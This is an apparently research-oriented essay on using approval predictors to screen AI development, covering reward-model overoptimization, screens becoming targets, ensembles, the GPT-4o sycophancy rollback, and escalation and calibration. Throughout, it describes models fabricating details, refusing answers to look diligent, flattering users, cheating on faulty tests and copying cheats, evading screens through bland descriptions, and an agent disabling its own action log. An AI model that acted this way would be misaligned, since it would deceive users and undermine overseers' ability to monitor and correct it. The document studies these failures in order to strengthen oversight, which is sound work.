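People who can't judge a product may still be able to judge the process that produced it. For a trained model, they could ask where the data came from, which tests the model had to pass, who could change the results, and what happened when a test failed. Answering these questions is much easier than predicting what billions of parameters will do, and one answer can cover many products.

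Large software companies already work partly in this way. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Meta's RADAR system automatically reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use. Those changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people had reviewed. RADAR takes risk into account, so people probably reviewed the more dangerous changes, and the difference in rates doesn't show that RADAR is 50 times as careful as a person. But the result suggests that Meta can identify a large class of changes that rarely cause trouble. Vaughan (2026) also describes a mid-sized software company where automated review overtook human review as output doubled, while the share of changes that developers later reversed held steady.

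Incidents and reversals are better evidence than approval, because a convincing explanation can't prevent a crash. However, they only reveal harm that somebody notices fairly soon. A model that reveals someone's address once in a million conversations could go a long time without causing a recorded incident or reversal.

A company that makes hundreds of thousands of small changes can measure how often its process lets a serious fault through. But if it releases 20 large models and none causes a disaster, the true disaster rate could still be as high as about 14% per release, by the same reasoning as for random audits. A good record therefore supports approving the next large model much less strongly than approving the next small edit.

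Planted flaws can partly make up for the short record. A company could insert leaky models into its own process and count how many get through. This would measure how well the process catches leaky models, even if no one can tell whether a particular model is leaky. The measurement would have the usual limits of planted cases.

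## What happens when a development process optimises against the predictor

Planted leaks can show how many leaky models get through a company's process, but that figure is no longer reliable once the process favours whatever passes the screen. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A predictor's score is partly quality and partly error:

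score = quality + error

Suppose an automated process proposes 1,000 changes to a training pipeline and keeps the one with the highest predicted approval. That change is probably better than average, but the predictor probably also overestimates its approval by an unusually large amount. With a million proposals, the process can find even larger overestimates.

If quality and error vary independently and both follow a normal distribution, the expected result is

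expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where quality and score are both measured from their averages, and Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, a change that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better on average. This is disappointing but harmless, because quality still rises with the score.

When a development process optimises against a real predictor, higher scores can eventually mean lower quality. For example, a predictor may have learned that good changes come with longer explanations, because that was true in its training data. A process that searches hard enough will then find high-scoring changes with 30-page explanations. Reviewers never rated changes like these, which may be worse than changes with short explanations.

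### The 2022 overoptimization laws

The standard measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed far more verdicts than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. This design gives an exact true reward, but it leaves out the difference between what people approve and what they would approve on reflection.

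To measure the amount of optimization, they used the KL divergence, which is larger the further a system's outputs have shifted from those of the starting model. One of their methods was best-of-n, where the system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In that case

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found these laws for the true reward:

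best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. Both depend on the proxy and the method. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n gives:

| Candidates (n) | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
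| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |

The reward peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2.5 here. Going from 100 candidates to 1,400 raises the reward very little, and 60,000 candidates give a slightly lower reward than 100, even though the proxy score rises throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it also held for up to 60,000.

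The two laws are hard to compare directly because a given KL divergence corresponds to less optimization in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. Best-of-n only selects among the starting model's own answers, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last, so KL divergence grows much faster in reinforcement learning.

Larger reward models helped, because β fell steadily as reward model size increased. If β were 0.1 instead of 0.2 in the example, the peak would double to 2.5 and come at about 200 billion candidates, far more than anyone would generate. Making the optimised model larger did not make overoptimisation worse, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

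They also warned that the laws might break down for models that can deliberately manipulate a proxy, which theirs were too weak to do. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), better reasoning in a reward model does not necessarily make it more robust to optimization.

### How much searching the labels can support

Gao and colleagues saw that more labels reduced the problem but found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their model, the gain in true reward from optimization can't exceed

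σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons used to train the predictor, σ is how much the true quality of outputs varies, and p is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given task. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If the labels set the limit, searching harder can't raise it, because the labels don't contain the information needed to identify better outputs.

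The ceiling on the gain rises very slowly with the number of labels. If every output is relevant to every task (p = 1), the gain is at most 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise the ceiling by only about 37%.

The 2022 laws describe where the peak falls for a given reward model, but not how it moves as labels accumulate. Aouad and colleagues suggest increasing the KL budget in line with the natural logarithm of the number of labels, so ten times as many labels would justify adding only about 2.3 nats. A company that searches a thousand times harder with the same labels because computing has become cheap is probably past the point where the search helps.

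Tests of the law used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, much smaller proxies, and up to 8,192 answers per question. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable reward when the labels were clean, and about 95% to 96% when random noise had changed a third of them. A plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The tests optimised with best-of-n and an idealised version of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers. The law still needs testing with human labels and real training.

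In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with reinforcement learning. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score. But the gold score levelled off instead of falling, which they attribute to a penalty on the KL divergence.

The models learned different bad habits depending on the predictor. One predictor rewarded confident details, and models trained on it made up details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions. Another rewarded displays of diligence. Models trained on it left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the starting model, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Both predictors had learned from the same pool of preference data and were about equally accurate, so nobody could have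 told from their accuracy which habit each would produce.

Quality can also fall instead of levelling off. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on a proxy reward, then tested it on 320 held-out examples. The model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier errors. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and much more legal jargon.

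### How a screen becomes a target

The same measure of pressure applies to a screen. If a process discards every output that the screen rejects and keeps the rest, the KL divergence between the outputs it keeps and the outputs it made is

KL = log(1 / share that passes)

The predictor in the earlier example, with a 10% miss rate and a 2% false alarm rate, passed 9,712 of 10,000 outputs, which gives a KL of about 0.03. Choosing the best of 100 outputs gives a KL of 3.6. Screening outputs once, when they were made without regard to the predictor, therefore applies almost no optimisation pressure, so the predictor's measured error rates should stay accurate.

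Retrying after a rejection changes this. Suppose the process keeps trying until something passes, and each attempt is independent of the last:

| Good attempts | Attempts that pass | KL | Accepted outputs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.1% | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 0.62 | 9.3% |
| 10% | 18.8% | 1.67 | 47.9% |
| 0% | 10.0% | 2.30 | 100% |

Retries do little harm on easy tasks, where the next attempt will probably be good. On a hard task where only one attempt in ten is good, almost half of what the process delivers is bad, even though the screen's error rates haven't changed. If a task has no acceptable solution, every output that passes is a bad one that the screen failed to catch.

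Limiting retries helps, and the screens for coding agents normally stop the agent or bring in the user after three refusals in a row. With three independent attempts, the chance that an impossible task yields an accepted output is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, but real attempts are rarely independent. An agent that gets a reason for each refusal can change the feature that caused the refusal without fixing the underlying fault, so its later attempts may be more likely to pass without being any better.

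Selecting developer systems by pass rate adds optimisation pressure against the screen even if no system ever retries. Suppose a company compares two AI systems that write pipeline changes. System A writes bad changes 3% of the time, and the screen misses 10% of them. System B writes bad changes 10% of the time, but in a bland style that makes the screen miss 95% of them. If the screen also rejects 2% of good changes, A's pass rate is 95.4% and B's is 97.7%. The company keeps B, and the share of changes that are both bad and accepted rises from 0.3% to 9.5%, even though neither system was trying to fool the screen. If the company repeats the comparison every week with variants of the winner, the effect accumulates.

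Training on the screen's verdicts is the strongest route to an evasive system, because it can build one in small steps by reinforcing whatever slightly raises the chance of passing, whereas selection can only pick one that already exists. The small models trained by Wen and colleagues became better at winning approval for wrong answers in this way.

### KL penalties and ensembles

Developers who train on a predictor's scores usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

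training reward = score − λ · KL

A larger λ keeps the system closer to its starting point. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited the damage but did not improve the true reward available at a given KL, though they suspected this result depended on their training settings.

The penalty relies on an assumption about the predictor's errors. Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so. For instance, one output in a million might contain some odd string of text that makes the predictor overrate it by 1,000 points. If training makes the system produce such outputs 1% of the time, the average score rises by about 10 points. The KL divergence is

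0.01 · log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.08

That is less than half the KL divergence of 0.19 produced by choosing the better of two outputs. Even with λ = 10, the penalty subtracts only 0.8 from the 10 points.

Rarer errors can raise the average score even more per unit of KL. If one output in a trillion gets an undeserved million points, producing such outputs 0.1% of the time raises the average score by 1,000 with a KL of only 0.02. The score can therefore grow without limit while the KL shrinks towards zero and true quality hardly changes. This doesn't happen when errors are normally distributed, because an error that occurs once in a million outputs is then less than five standard deviations, so producing it 1% of the time adds less than 0.05 standard deviations to the average score.

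A cap on the score removes the extreme version of the problem, and a pass/fail verdict is already capped. A system trained on such verdicts would need a KL divergence of about 6.9 nats from its starting point to switch entirely to a kind of bad output that it originally produced once in 1,000 times. A moderate KL penalty can discourage that switch, but it would equally discourage a switch to a good kind of output that was just as rare at the start.

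Another remedy is to train several predictors and trust a high score only if they agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used groups of five. One of its methods takes the lowest score, and another takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement. If three predictors give one change 9, 8 and 2 and another 6, 6 and 5, taking the lowest score ranks the second change higher (5 against 2), even though the first has the higher average (6.3 against 5.7).

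In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, both ensemble methods eliminated overoptimization, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, they also needed a small KL penalty. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent overoptimization, and performance suffered. The ensembles' success is impressive because their five predictors shared the same training data and underlying model, and differed only in random details of training.

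The 2026 results are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues trained a model using the lower of the scores from two predictors built on different model families. AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% when training used a single predictor. Two predictors give less protection than five, and the studies measured success differently, so the newer result doesn't refute the older one. But it suggests that predictors built on different model families can still make the same mistakes.

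An ensemble also does not protect against errors in the labels. If reviewers never noticed that a certain kind of model leaks addresses, every predictor trained on their verdicts will learn to predict approval for it, and the predictors will all agree.

### Fresh labels

If the process has moved into territory that the predictor doesn't know, people can label some of its new outputs and retrain the predictor. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit. If reinforcement learning covers the same total distance in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true reward becomes

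d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 10, a single round gives about 5.4 and four rounds give about 8.2. This assumes each new reward model is as good as the last. The formula must fail at some point, since otherwise endless retraining would bring endless improvement. Fresh labels leave α unchanged, so they don't remove the ordinary noise that makes a high score partly luck. The survey on reward hacking reports that the gains from repeated retraining shrink from one round to the next.

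A subtler problem arises when the process improves. Suppose a pipeline change has to protect privacy and also speed up training, and a company has a separate predictor for privacy. It tests this predictor by checking how often a change that reviewers accepted gets a higher score than one they rejected, counting ties as half. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show that even a perfect privacy predictor scores only

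1 − q/2

on this test, where q is the share of rejected changes that protect privacy and fail for another reason. At first, q might be 20%, and the perfect predictor scores 0.90. Once the process has learned to protect privacy almost every time, nearly all rejections are about speed. If q is 97%, the same perfect predictor scores 0.515, barely better than a coin toss.

The company might conclude that the predictor has broken and retrain it on recent changes. But recent changes contain almost no privacy violations, so the new version can lose its ability to recognize them. Cieślak and Łubiński produced this kind of damage in experiments on text and on heart recordings. In the heart-recording experiments, the retrained checkers let through more violations. Keeping examples of old failures in the training data prevented the damage, so a company should keep its library of past and planted violations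 even after the process seems to have stopped committing them.

### A signal of user approval in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had, among other changes to training, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

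A thumbs-up is close to pure actual approval, since the user clicks at once and may never find out whether the advice was good. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and did not blame the ratings alone.

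Before release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The company went by the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured much the same kind of approval that training had just increased.

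A second predictor that plays no part in training should measure something different from the first. If the first predictor's scores keep rising and the second's do not, the process is probably exploiting errors in the first. But this comparison only detects faults that lower the second score. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of learned visual rewards for robots, describes robots whose overall success rate rose while one kind of failure became more common. A second predictor that measured only overall success would have shown just the improvement.

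Using the second predictor to make decisions also puts optimisation pressure on it. If a company trains 20 versions of a system and releases the one that the second predictor scores highest, it has run best-of-20 selection against its own safeguard. Wang and colleagues tested a milder use, in which a large disagreement between two predictors triggered a check by the gold model. The gold model's score then replaced the predictor's, and an undeservedly high score was penalised.

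Checking outputs when disagreement reached a set level worked better than no checks, raising the judges' preference for the trained model from 66.6% to 73.1%. Slightly more outputs than expected fell just below that level, which is a faint sign of evasion, though the difference from training with random checks was not statistically clear. Random checks gave about as much improvement per check and had no threshold to stay under. Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones.

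### Cheating that spreads without training

These routes all involve selecting or training systems, but AI agents that share their work can also learn a way past the screen from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed. The agents had instructions not to write code aimed at specific tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

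Agents based on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

Vaid considers two explanations, and both probably contribute. Agents may take the "accepted" label as permission. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading only a sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. The record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why most of them copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

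The second explanation is more troubling for a screen. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record (34%) also cheated. Rejection did help, since the share was far below 94%, but it was still far above 7%. If a screen blocks a bad output but leaves it where other agents can read it, they can still learn the technique. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

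Correcting a miss afterwards undoes only part of the harm. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, 82% of agents cheated if the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, compared with 20% if it had no label. If an audit finds a miss a week later, agents may already have copied it many times.

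Cheating carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so replacing agents between tasks may be an easy precaution.

These tasks correspond to the bottom row of the table on retries, because no honest solution could pass. Cheating would presumably spread less in ordinary work, where an honest agent can usually succeed. How much it spreads also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

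### Separating development from application

Drexler's remedy of separating development from application protects the finished product. A customer-service model that no longer changes after release can't retry against the approval predictor or learn from its predictions.

The pressure here, however, comes from the development side, and Drexler's account allows for it. He expects human guidance to supply feedback signals that help train the components used in research and to help decide which projects get resources. He also notes that learning algorithms in effect compete for their developers' approval, since developers keep some and discard others. If an approval predictor supplies those signals or makes those choices, the development process is optimising against it.

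If the company measures success by pass rate, the easiest way to succeed may be to describe a bad change blandly. Drexler might reply that optimization keeps systems focused, because he expects it to weed out activities that waste resources without helping with the task. But exploiting a predictor's errors isn't wasteful in this sense, because it can raise the pass rate.

A company could instead use one predictor to guide development and another to decide what to release. The first would lose accuracy as systems were optimised against it, so the company would replace it regularly. The second would evaluate each finished system once, and the company would never use its results in training or to choose between developer systems. Some researchers would also hide it from the developer systems altogether. This separation is hard to maintain because a company whose system fails the final evaluation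 will want to fix the system and submit it again. After enough resubmissions, the company is optimising against the second predictor too.

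## New cases and when to ask a person

Even a development process that never learns to exploit its screen will eventually produce something the predictor has no basis for judging. A case is novel for a predictor if it differs from the training data in a way that matters to the judgment. A pipeline change in an unfamiliar programming language isn't novel if people would judge the same change the same way in a familiar one.

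Whether a case is new is a separate question from whether it is difficult. Suppose an automated process proposes dropping a test that fails one time in fifty for no clear reason. The company has records of 400 similar proposals, and reviewers approved 55% of them. The case is familiar but difficult, and a predicted 55% chance of approval may be about as good as any predictor could give.

Suppose an AI agent proposes to switch off the log of its own actions to save disk space. Any reviewer would refuse within seconds. The training data contain hundreds of approved requests to delete old log files but no request like this one, because earlier agents had no access to their own logs. The predictor might therefore give it a 96% chance of approval. A few labelled examples would correct that error, whereas another hundred decisions about unreliable tests would hardly change the 55%.

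Research produces novel cases because its purpose is to try things nobody has tried. Each success also makes the existing records of human verdicts less relevant. Once a company adopts a new training method, later proposals build on it, but most of those verdicts concern systems that didn't use it.

### Predicting concern

Drexler expects concern to be easier to predict than approval. He suggests that expected concern, together with uncertainty about approval, should prompt a request for human advice. Both conditions are needed, as some invented figures show:

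| Proposed change | Predicted approval | Predicted concern | Screen's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one of two equally good names for a file | 50% | 1% | Pass |
| Train on support chats with invented names | 50% | 80% | Escalate |
| Train on unfiltered support chats | 4% | 95% | Block |

Escalation requires both uncertainty and concern. People would have to decide on file names if uncertainty alone triggered it, and if concern alone did, they would have to reject the unfiltered chats by hand even though the predictor already gives the right answer.

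Concern is plausibly easier to predict than approval, though Drexler offers no evidence for this. Concern depends mostly on the subject, such as privacy, money or whether anyone can undo the change. Whether people approve also depends on the details and how they weigh them. Subjects probably carry over to new technology better than verdicts do. For example, few people have written about AI agents that switch off their own logs, but many have written about guards who switch off cameras. GPT-5 also predicted fairly well how much people would disagree about moral scenarios, which gives the idea some indirect support.

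The approach fails when a new kind of change doesn't resemble anything people have worried about, or when its description hides the resemblance. "Reduce disk usage by disabling verbose output" could describe the agent's request accurately without suggesting surveillance or accountability. A company could refer requests to people at lower levels of predicted concern, but then people would also have to review much of the ordinary work on customer data. Drexler wants to avoid overusing human advice. He expects systems to learn from the advice they get and to share what they learn, so people might need to settle each new kind of question only a few times.

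### A human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano proposed consulting people by chance. In his essay Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, the system makes each decision as follows:

1. It flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a very small probability, such as 0.001%.
2. If the coin comes up heads, it sends the case and the relevant context to a person, who may answer long after the decision.
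3. Whichever way the coin lands, it predicts what the person would say if consulted.
4. It acts on that prediction.

The person's answer then becomes training data for the predictor. If the system makes 10 million decisions, people review about 100 of them. The system doesn't wait for their answers, so they can spend hours on a case it decided in seconds. The predictor therefore learns what people approve after careful thought, rather than what they click when a prompt interrupts them. Christiano suggests that even a whole democracy could be the overseer, because the process can work even with such long delays.

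Selecting cases for human review at random matters because developers usually collect labels before they use the system, and the labelled cases may differ from those that come up later. For example, if a company always reviewed Friday's changes, and the process saved its routine maintenance for Fridays, the predictor would learn mostly about maintenance. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano points out that random selection after the decision removes any systematic difference between labelled and unlabelled cases. As long as the learner can't predict which cases will be selected, it also can't behave well only when someone is going to check. He thinks most current systems don't need such strict randomness, but he finds it reassuring that a robust method exists and takes fairly little extra effort.

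This guarantee covers typical performance, so it offers little protection against rare new cases. If 20 of the 10 million decisions involve agents' logs, the chance that a person sees any of them is about 1 in 5,000. The predictor then has to generalise from other evidence. Christiano expects sophisticated AI to be good at this, just as someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them.

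According to Arbital's text, a weak predictor will make mistakes that a human overseer would have caught. Christiano responds that differences between the system's preferences and the overseer's at least won't cause it to fail. This helps little if the log is already inaccurate. He also proposes a useful test, comparing how well the AI and a hurried person predict the result of long deliberation. If the AI does better, the objection to automating the decision is much weaker.

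Christiano also concedes that the overseen system has to "go along with it". A flexible system that tried to exclude people would have many opportunities, and the loop doesn't change that. The predictor is one more part that can fail, though he considers it a minor addition to the many that already exist.

### Accepting only confident predictions

A screen can also use selective prediction, which means accepting the predictor's verdict only if its confidence reaches a threshold and sending every other case to a person. The screen's coverage is the share of cases it decides without a person. A higher threshold reduces coverage, and it also reduces the error rate among the decided cases if more confident verdicts are more often correct.

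Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to choose the threshold so that a language-model judge agrees with people at a guaranteed rate. The user sets a maximum rate of disagreement, α, and a small probability, δ, that the guarantee fails. The method then looks for a threshold λ for which

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It needs a calibration set, which is a sample of cases that people have labelled, typically 500 in these experiments. The method starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it calculates how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be, and it stops before this upper bound exceeds α.

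Suppose α and δ are both 10%. At a strict threshold, the judge decides 200 of the calibration cases and disagrees with people on 12, or 6%. The upper bound is about 9%, so this threshold is acceptable. At a looser threshold, the judge decides 300 cases and disagrees on 27, or 9%. That is under 10%, but the upper bound is about 11.5%, so the method keeps the stricter threshold.

This caution makes a large difference. In a test on real chatbot conversations, the target was 85% agreement with people, and GPT-4 agreed with them about 78% of the time when it decided every case. When Jung and colleagues set GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement alone, GPT-4 reached the target in 54% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The full method, which tries cheaper models before GPT-4, reached the target in 91% of the splits and decided 63% of the cases.

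The method measures confidence by prompting a judge several times with different examples of human choices and treating disagreement among the answers as a sign of doubt. This seems to detect difficult cases well, since people agreed with each other less on the cases the method declined to judge (81.5%) than on those it decided (90.2%). But it may miss novel cases, because the judge could make the same mistake every time on a new kind of change.

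Conformal methods offer similar guarantees. They use a predictor's errors on labelled cases to set limits for new ones, without assuming that the errors follow any particular distribution. *SCOPE* (2026) uses such a method to keep the error rate among accepted judgments below a chosen level. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) also bounds this error rate, but has the judge try a second mode of evaluation before abstaining, which lets it decide more cases by itself.

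### Why novelty breaks the guarantees

These guarantees require new cases to resemble the calibration data. The usual formal condition is exchangeability, which means that if someone shuffled a new case in among the calibration cases, nothing would systematically set it apart. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) acknowledges that its guarantee relies on this condition, which a change in the cases can break.

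Jung and colleagues calibrated the method on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another, which is a mild change. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging for a company that switches to a new version of its coding agent. But people were still comparing chatbots' answers to ordinary questions, so the agent's request to switch off its log is a much bigger change than the one tested.

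*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proved that no amount of unlabelled data can fix this without further assumptions. Suppose a company has thousands of examples of a new kind of change but no human verdicts on any of them. Whether people would approve 25% of these changes or 75%, the company's data could be the same, so any method would give the same estimate. An estimate of 50% is wrong by 25 points in either case, and any other estimate is further off in one of them.

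A guarantee on the error rate can also hold while the predictor gets every novel case wrong. If a screen accepts 10,000 verdicts with an error rate of at most 5%, the guarantee allows up to 500 errors. The predictor could wrongly approve all 50 examples of a new kind of change and stay within that limit, even if those were the most harmful errors in the batch.

A few labels for a new kind of case can help considerably. Afrin and Shihab had language-model judges estimate whether answers were correct in eight domains, including mathematics, coding and summarising. They adjusted the judges' probabilities using labels from one domain and applied the adjustment to another. A common two-parameter adjustment made the probabilities worse in 34% of transfers. A simpler adjustment did so in 13% when fitted to the old domain and 9% when fitted to 16 labels from the new one, so some of the improvement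 came from its simplicity. The study measured correctness, not approval, but it suggests that a company should ask people about the first dozen or two cases of any new kind. The company would first need a way to detect that the kind is new.

### Whether confidence predicts errors

In recent tests, predictors' confidence was usually too high but often still useful for ranking cases. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 mostly gave their verdicts 90% to 100% confidence but were right much less often. Overconfidence also depends on how developers obtain the confidence figure. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the probabilities a judge assigned to its possible output words implied an average confidence of 98% in one group of verdicts, but 61% of those verdicts were right. When the researchers instead asked the judge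 to state a probability, its most confident group of verdicts averaged 88% confidence, and 76% were right.

Developers can reduce overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the score s by a number T before converting it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s/T))

A score of 4 gives 98% confidence when T is 1, but 55% when T is 20. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) needed a T of about 20 for one small open model, which cut the model's average calibration error from as much as 0.40 to at most 0.06. But the model was hardly better than guessing on hard benchmarks, so its corrected confidence was nearly useless for deciding which cases to escalate. Retaining 97% of a stronger judge's accuracy required sending that judge 92% to 100% of cases, and choosing them at random worked about as well.

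Neither method separates novelty from difficulty. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tried to do so with a reward model that compares two answers and calculates

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/u))

Here g is the model's ordinary estimate of how much better A is. The value u starts at 1 and grows as the case gets further from the training data. If g is 3, a familiar case gets 95% and an unfamiliar one with u = 1.4 gets about 90%. A screen with a cut-off at 85% would accept both, but a separate limit on u would flag the unfamiliar one.

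The model's average u was higher on two benchmarks than on data like its training data, and it made more mistakes on cases with a high u. Xu and colleagues sent those cases to DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger judge. Escalating 42.5% of one benchmark raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%, while escalating the same number of cases at random raised it to 89.1%. Escalating only 1.9% raised it to 88.0%, over a third of the largest gain possible from so few cases. However, the model measures distance using its own internal representation of a case. If its representations of switching off an agent's log and deleting old log files are very similar, u stays low and the request passes.

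Other methods estimate uncertainty from disagreement among several predictors. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four approaches and found that none was best throughout. The underlying model's size and previous training mattered more than the choice of approach, and larger models seemed to be more overconfident. Training a model to state its uncertainty also helps, but *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that calibration often remained poor on unfamiliar kinds of task. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

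*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports the test closest to research, in which a frontier model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, which implies about 54 successes, but it settled only 9. It was much better at ranking the conjectures than at estimating its chances. It settled 3 of the 8 that it rated at 80% to 89%, but only 2 of the 42 that it rated at 50% to 59%. The model was predicting its own success, not anyone's approval. If approval predictors behave similarly on new research, a company could use their scores to decide which outputs people should see first, but it shouldn't pass an output just because its score is high.

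### A review budget

Suppose a process produces 10,000 outputs a week and a careful review of each takes ten minutes. Reviewing everything would take 1,667 hours. Escalating 3% would take 50 hours, and auditing another 1%, drawn at random from all outputs, would take about 17. Together, that is about 4% of the time full review would need.

Now suppose 100 of the outputs are bad:

| Kind of fault | Bad outputs | What the screen does | Chance that audits include at least one |
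|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60 | Blocks them | 45% |
| Unfamiliar, but raises predicted concern | 25 | Escalates them | 22% |
| Unfamiliar, raises no concern, recurs every week | 10 | Passes them | 10% |
| Unfamiliar, raises no concern, occurs once | 5 different faults | Passes them | 1% for each fault |

Escalation is a far more productive use of reviewers' time than auditing. If reviewers recognise every fault, they find a bad output every two hours on escalated cases, whereas audits take about 110 hours to find one of the 15 bad outputs that passed. But of the two routes, only audits can reveal the predictor's confident mistakes. If the recurring fault continues at the same rate, audits have a 95% chance of finding it within 30 weeks, by which time about 300 bad outputs will have passed. The one-off faults will almost certainly get past both routes. So will faults that reviewers can't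 detect in ten minutes, and the reviewers' mistaken approvals then become training labels.

Escalating more cases can let more bad ones through, because tired reviewers catch less. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which treats human attention as a limited budget for overseeing coding agents, found that safety peaked at an escalation rate below 100%. In the example, suppose reviewers who see 300 cases catch 90% of the 25 bad ones, or about 22. If the company escalated 2,000 cases, these might include 32 bad ones, but reviewers who caught only half would stop 16. An attacker could also exploit reviewers' limits by flooding them with doubtful requests to get a bad one through.

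Both routes produce labels for retraining the predictor, but a company shouldn't simply pool them. About 8% of escalated outputs are bad, compared with 1% of all outputs, and they include none of the predictor's confident approvals. A standard correction is to weight each label by the number of outputs it represents. An escalated case counts once, because people review every one, while an audited case that the screen had passed counts 100 times. One audited mistake can then strongly affect the next version of the predictor, which is desirable if the fault is common but risky if the reviewer was wrong.

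A company is safer if it follows up a surprising audit before retraining the predictor. If a reviewer finds that an agent has switched off its own log, the company can search past outputs for similar requests and send the next 16 to people, which takes less than three hours. Meanwhile, it can block such requests with a fixed rule, so that safety doesn't depend on how well the predictor learns from so few examples.

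## Changes over time in what people approve

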